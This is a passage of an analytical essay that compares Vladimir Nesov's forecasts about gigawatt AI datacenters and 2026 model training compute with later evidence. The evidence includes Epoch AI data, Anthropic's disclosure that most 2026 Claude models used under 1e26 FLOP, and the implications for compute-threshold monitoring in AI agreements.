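Google's sites are much smaller than the others in the table. In June 2026, the largest Google campus in Epoch AI's data, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100-equivalents. The newsletter article *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* counts four Google campuses in Ohio as one cluster and projects that it will reach 1 GW by 2026. Three of them, in New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster, had a total of about 520,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's June data, half of Nesov's threshold.

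Meta is the least certain of the five. ITPro described Prometheus as a 1 GW cluster when Meta announced it, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* doesn't project a gigawatt of hardware power there until 2028. The 676 MW figure for late November assumes that two gas power plants started on schedule. Satellite estimates can also be very wrong. Epoch's June data put Prometheus at about 680,000 H100-equivalents in mid-May, but its later figure for the same date is 419,000.

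Four other Meta campuses, in Texas, Indiana, Idaho and Minnesota, had 170,000-200,000 each by about the middle of the year, according to the June data. Together with Prometheus, they would total 1.5 million. But Meta's recommendation systems for ads and feeds used perhaps half its compute in 2025. So Meta probably had enough chips for a system like Abilene, but there is little evidence that it connected them into one and reserved them for it.

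### How long construction took

No site in the table reached a gigawatt within the 11-12 months Nesov gave as a minimum. Colossus 2 was the quickest, partly because xAI started with an existing warehouse. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the site had 200 MW of capacity six months after the purchase in March 2025, and that a full gigawatt seemed possible three months later. The site didn't get close to a gigawatt until June 2026, more than 15 months after land clearing began.

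At Abilene, the first building took 16 months from land clearing to operation. The last six took 14 to 20 months after Crusoe announced that work on them had begun. New Carlisle's build time depends on the starting point. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch saw land clearing in February 2024 and estimates that those seven buildings began operating in June 2025, 16 months later.

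The clearest test is the northern part of Prometheus, where Meta began clearing land in June 2025, the month of Nesov's post. Meta put its chips in weatherproof tents, which looked finished by August 2026, but the site then had to wait for a power plant. If the plant started in late November, as Epoch assumes, the project took 18 months.

Nesov was right that work on the 2026 systems had to be starting by mid-2025, and the actual construction times support this better than his own estimate did. But he was too pessimistic about which companies had started. Amazon, Meta and xAI were all building at this scale, though he doubted that even Amazon was, "let alone Meta or xAI". According to Epoch, Amazon's first seven Indiana buildings were running within days of his post.

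### Was there a sixth company?

Microsoft is the best candidate for a counterexample to Nesov's claim. Its Atlanta datacenter had 769,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's late-2026 ranking, and its Wisconsin datacenter had about 450,000 in the June data. Epoch lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of the two sites. Microsoft also develops its own models, but Epoch doesn't know how much compute they get and says that Microsoft's in-house effort, like Amazon's, could be quite large. If Microsoft kept most of these chips for itself and was trying to build AGI, Nesov's claim would be wrong. If OpenAI uses most of them, they are just further evidence that OpenAI belongs on the list.

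No Chinese developer seems to have come close. The largest Chinese site in Epoch's June data, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, had 130,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of Abilene's total. Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data, lists about 213,000 Nvidia H20s there rather than Huawei chips. Nvidia slowed the H20 down to comply with US export rules, so even 130,000 may be too high. Coverage of China is thin, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names Nesov's five as the developers with the most compute in 2025-2026, but adds that the selection largely reflects Epoch's greater familiarity with US companies. A Chinese company could also rent chips abroad. One Malaysian site with no listed user was due to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October.

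Safe Superintelligence doesn't qualify either, since it was still waiting for most of the Nvidia systems it had secured in July.

### Results by claim

| Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene reaches 400,000 chips and about 1 GW in 2026 | Yes or very nearly, at least four months behind Crusoe's schedule | Strong for six buildings, moderate for the last two |
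| Such a system costs $35-45bn | Epoch's estimate is $31bn | Weak, because it uses a general rate per megawatt |
| OpenAI clearly has enough | Yes | Strong |
| Google clearly has enough, but might not use it for training | Enough chips, in many mid-sized campuses | Strong for the chips, weak for the training share |
| Anthropic plausibly has enough | Yes, by renting from several companies | Strong for the total, weak for the links between sites |
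| xAI plausibly has enough | Yes, and it had the first single site of this size | Strong for the site, weak for its own share |
| Meta plausibly has enough | Probably, if several campuses count | Weak |
| No sixth company does | None identified, with Microsoft as the main doubt | Moderate for the US, weaker for China |
| Work had to be starting by mid-2025 | All three sites near or above 1 GW began earlier, and the fastest took over 15 months | Fairly strong |
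| xAI had to raise $30-35bn in 2025 | It spent $12.7bn on AI infrastructure that year and still reached the threshold | Moderate, since it may have raised more than it spent |

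## How much compute did the models of 2026 use?

AI companies keep their training compute mostly secret, so there is no list of models to compare with Nesov's projections. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. By Nesov's calculations, a single training run on the finished Abilene campus could use 40 times that amount. On December 5, he lowered his estimates for Anthropic's models.

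### The estimates before the disclosure

In May 2025, Nesov estimated that a training run using all of Abilene would use 4e27 BF16 FLOP. By mid-2026 he put the largest model of the year at only 1.3e27 FP8 FLOP. At 120 tokens per active parameter and 8x sparsity, that is enough compute to train a model with 1.3 trillion active and 10 trillion total parameters. He guessed that this model was Claude Mythos 5, from the tier above Anthropic's Opus models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly came from a run of the same size.

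Nesov based his estimate for Opus 4 on Anthropic's December 2024 announcement that Project Rainier would have five times the computing power used to train its current leading models. He took Rainier to be equivalent to 250,000 H100s, which implied that those models were trained on the equivalent of 50,000. Three months of training on that many chips comes to about 3e26 FP8 FLOP, enough for a model with 650 billion active parameters. The weak point is his assumption that "current" models included Opus 4, which Anthropic had probably finished pretraining but had not released. The only Opus model available by then was Opus 3.

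He also guessed that Anthropic built every version up to Opus 4.8 on that pretraining run. One commenter thought this was impossible because Anthropic changed the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Another noted that Opus 4.5 was faster than 4.0 and cost a third as much, which suggests a smaller model. Nesov answered that a company can swap tokenizers by retraining the first and last few layers. He attributed the lower price to Amazon's Trainium 2 racks, which weren't available in quantity when Opus 4.0 came out. He still counted the tokenizer change as evidence against his guess.

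### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used under 1e26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He was replying to a proposal from OpenAI as part of an argument about how to slow AI development. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same on X. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that some of the models were well below that number and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms.

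The statement covers one company and "most" of its models. It includes reinforcement learning, as McCandlish clarified, so Anthropic isn't leaving out a large second stage of training. There is no figure for Mythos or for Fable, which is in the same tier, and either could be far above 1e26. The statement also omits the number format. It is unclear how Anthropic counts distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If it counts only the small model's own training, the total leaves out the larger model's compute.

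Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the old estimate for Opus. The 4.x models made up a good part of Anthropic's 2026 releases, and Nesov had estimated them at three times the limit.

### The revision of December 5

Nesov's revision is a comment in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He reads the disclosure as consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 using more than 1e26 FLOP. He thinks some Opus models must have used less, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

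The simplest correction would be to divide the compute for Opus 4.x by four and its active parameters by two. But Nesov had checked his figure of 650 billion active parameters against reports about Anthropic's profits. SemiAnalysis had put the gross margin on Opus 4.8 at over 80%, and he estimated 83-84%. A model half the size would be cheaper to serve, which would make the estimated margin too high unless Anthropic's chips ran at only about 30% of their peak speed while serving it, rather than the 60-70% he had assumed.

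So he changed several assumptions by smaller amounts. He now guesses that Anthropic trained Opus 4.x in BF16 on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, with 60 tokens per active parameter instead of 120, and that utilization in serving is around 40%. Under these assumptions, the model has about 450 billion active parameters. The numbers are consistent, because 25,000 H100s produce about 8e25 BF16 FLOP in three months, and training 450 billion parameters on 27 trillion tokens takes 7e25. Under his old assumptions, the model would have needed 78 trillion tokens.

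The fourfold drop in FLOP is only a twofold drop in hardware, because an H100 does half as many operations per second in BF16. The last column of the table removes this effect by converting each estimate into the number of H100s needed to do the work in three months.

| Date of estimate | Subject | FLOP | Format | H100s for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A run using all of Abilene | 4e27 | BF16 | 1.3 million |
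| Mid-2026 | Largest model of 2026 | 1.3e27 | FP8 | 200,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Opus 4.x | 3e26 | FP8 | 50,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Largest model of 2027 | 6e27 | FP8 | 950,000 |
| Dec 2026 | Opus 4.x | About 8e25 | BF16 | 25,000 |
| Dec 2026 | Fable 5.0, if the guess is right | 3e26 | BF16 | 95,000 |
| Dec 2026 | Anthropic's next large run | 1.5e27 | BF16 | 470,000 |

The Fable figure is the least certain. Nesov introduces it with an "if" in an argument about international agreements, and Anthropic has published nothing that would confirm it. The last row is for a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed to January 2027. That run needs about half the hardware that Nesov earlier estimated for a model of that generation.

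Nesov's change from 120 to 60 tokens per parameter is somewhat suspect. It amounts to replacing Meta's ratio for dense models with the older Chinchilla ratio of 20. No new experiment supports the lower number, and he picked it because it helps reconcile a compute limit with reported profit margins. Other combinations of format, ratio and utilization would also reconcile them.

### Why the models used so little of the available hardware

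By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could together perform 1e26 BF16 FLOP in two and a half days at 40% utilization.

Time lags explain part of the gap. Abilene reached its full size too late for any model released in 2026, because a model needs months of training and testing before release. The lag for Opus is much longer in Nesov's account, since he dates the pretraining of Opus 4 to late 2024, before Rainier was running. That would explain why the 4.x models used little compute, but not why Anthropic kept using an old base model when it had the chips for a bigger one. It also wouldn't explain Opus 5.0's low compute, if that model is under 1e26 as well.

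Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9bn on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. Spending then rose to nearly $10bn in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

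Finished training runs can hardly account for the research share. At Nesov's rate for Abilene, 1e26 BF16 FLOP costs around $80 million, or 1% of the half-year bill. It would cost more on older chips, but ten models trained with that much compute each would still be a small part of the total. The rest presumably went into experiments, runs that Anthropic abandoned, and larger models such as Mythos and its unreleased successors.

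Anthropic has published a little about how it divides its research compute. Compute allocation is one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). In the week of July 13-20, safety work used about 6% of AI research compute and research done by AI itself used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure shows how much compute went into the largest pretraining runs, which is needed to test Nesov's projections.

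Nesov was skeptical of claims that better algorithms improve training efficiency three- or fourfold every year. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he argued that most algorithmic improvements help only the models of their time and don't add up over the years. By his reading of one comparison of model designs, the lasting ones improved efficiency about 5x over six years. He also suspected that better data stops helping once models get larger and need more of it.

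Patel and Han got similar numbers in a September 2026 paper, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better recipes were equivalent to 3.7x more compute, close to Nesov's 5x, and better data was equivalent to 12x more. But their largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 1e26, so the experiment can't show whether the data gains persist at the scale where Nesov doubted them.

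Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against the skeptical view. Nesov estimates that GPT-4.5, which was trained on the 2024 generation of hardware, used about 3e26 BF16 FLOP. Two years later, some models that pushed the frontier needed less than a third of that. Reinforcement learning is responsible for some of the improvement, and distillation may be too, but better pretraining probably also contributed. Nesov now thinks that new pretraining methods worth about 3x in compute became available in 2026.

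But efficiency can't be the whole explanation, because a company that gets three times as much out of each chip could also train a much stronger model on all of its chips. Anthropic released mostly small models, which suggests that it had better uses for the hardware or that customers wanted something cheaper and faster than the largest model it could train.

### What the loss curves add

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published first, on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the loss as a shared measure of progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models.

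The decline was uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the research group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

More compute, better algorithms and better data can all lower the loss, and the curve doesn't show how much each contributed. METR's Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the speedup in AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then succeeded in March 2026 with a model known as Spud. It then used two years of accumulated research and unused hardware in a few progressively larger runs. If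 that is right, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up, and its 2026 models may have used far more compute than its 2025 models.

The older values support this. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces several from Kaplan's article, with scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
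| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, which fits Nesov's guess that OpenAI built these models on one pretraining run. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which raised o3 well above GPT-4.5 even though GPT-4.5 had better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses were almost identical, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. So a lab could make a lot of progress for a year or more without a larger pretraining run.

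Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The last of them has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Nesov suspects that even this model is about the size of Fable and that its strength comes from the new methods.

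He also infers from the curves that both companies keep training their base models after the first release. This is a problem for his size estimates, which assume compute-optimal training, because a model that keeps training can be compute-optimal at only one point. Versions after that point have had more training than is ideal for their size, so the formula would overestimate it.

### Did hardware keep models small?

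In late 2025, Nesov made two forecasts in the *Shortform* posts based on how much memory each company's racks had. He expected OpenAI to keep a fairly small flagship model until mid to late 2026, when it would have enough NVL72 racks for a bigger one. OpenAI could release a bigger model earlier only with high prices or tight usage limits. Google and Anthropic would have Google's Ironwood chips in very large linked groups, so he thought Gemini 4 and Opus 5 might reach tens of trillions of total parameters at the end of 2026 or the start of 2027.

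The racks arrived roughly on the schedule he gave. Nvidia's customers had bought 27,000 GB200 and 21,000 GB300 racks by about the middle of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*. Abilene had only about 1,400 racks running at the start of the year and 2,800 by the summer. OpenAI's loss also stayed near its old level until early 2026, as one would expect if it had kept its base model small.

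It is much less clear whether the racks were the reason. According to gw, trouble with pretraining held OpenAI back, and more racks for serving wouldn't have fixed that. The evidence from GPT-4.5 is mixed. OpenAI trained a larger model but didn't keep it as the flagship, and at the 7 trillion parameters Nesov estimated, it would have been slow on the servers of the time. But when enough NVL72 racks became available, OpenAI still didn't release a version with reasoning training, which Nesov noticed but couldn't explain.

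The forecast for Opus 5 looks wrong, at least by Nesov's own later estimates. He now thinks Opus 5.0 may have used less than 1e26 FLOP. At his revised ratio of 60 tokens per parameter, that allows at most 530 billion active parameters, or 4.2 trillion in total at 8x sparsity. But Anthropic gave its biggest models a new name, so Mythos and Fable are the better test. In mid-2026, Nesov guessed that Mythos 5 had 10 trillion parameters. If Fable 5.0 used 3e26 BF16 FLOP, the same ratio and sparsity give about 7 trillion. Both are well short of "tens of trillions", though higher sparsity could close the gap.

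Google has not disclosed the size of Gemini 4, so the Gemini half of the forecast cannot yet be checked. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 models, and Anthropic has not disclosed the size of any Claude model discussed here. Epoch AI says that little is known about the architecture of closed frontier models in general.

### Lower compute and the verification of AI agreements

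California's SB 53 applies to models above 1e26 operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below that threshold. McCandlish said that since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 1e25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

An international agreement is harder to repair, because enforcing it means finding developers who hide their work. The user backslashN opened the thread with this problem. Many proposals for such agreements rely on monitoring large datacenters. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If a frontier model needs less than 1e26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, or may already be. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan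 A had modeled and that a pause couldn't last as long. The commenter also took the disclosure as a sign that algorithmic advances are easier to find than expected, and Plan A would make each one public.

Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3e26 BF16 FLOP and the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching Fable 5.0 would still take 1e26, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. The models under 1e26 in Anthropic's statement are mostly weaker, so on this view they are little evidence of the compute those capabilities need.

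If Nesov's guess about Fable is roughly right, his reply rebuts the claim that the limit has already been passed, but it is less reassuring about the next few years. About 32,000 H100s could do 1e26 BF16 FLOP in three months, but a group willing to take a year could do it with 8,000, which need around 12 megawatts. Another threefold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 4 megawatts, and Nesov doesn't say in his reply how soon one might come.
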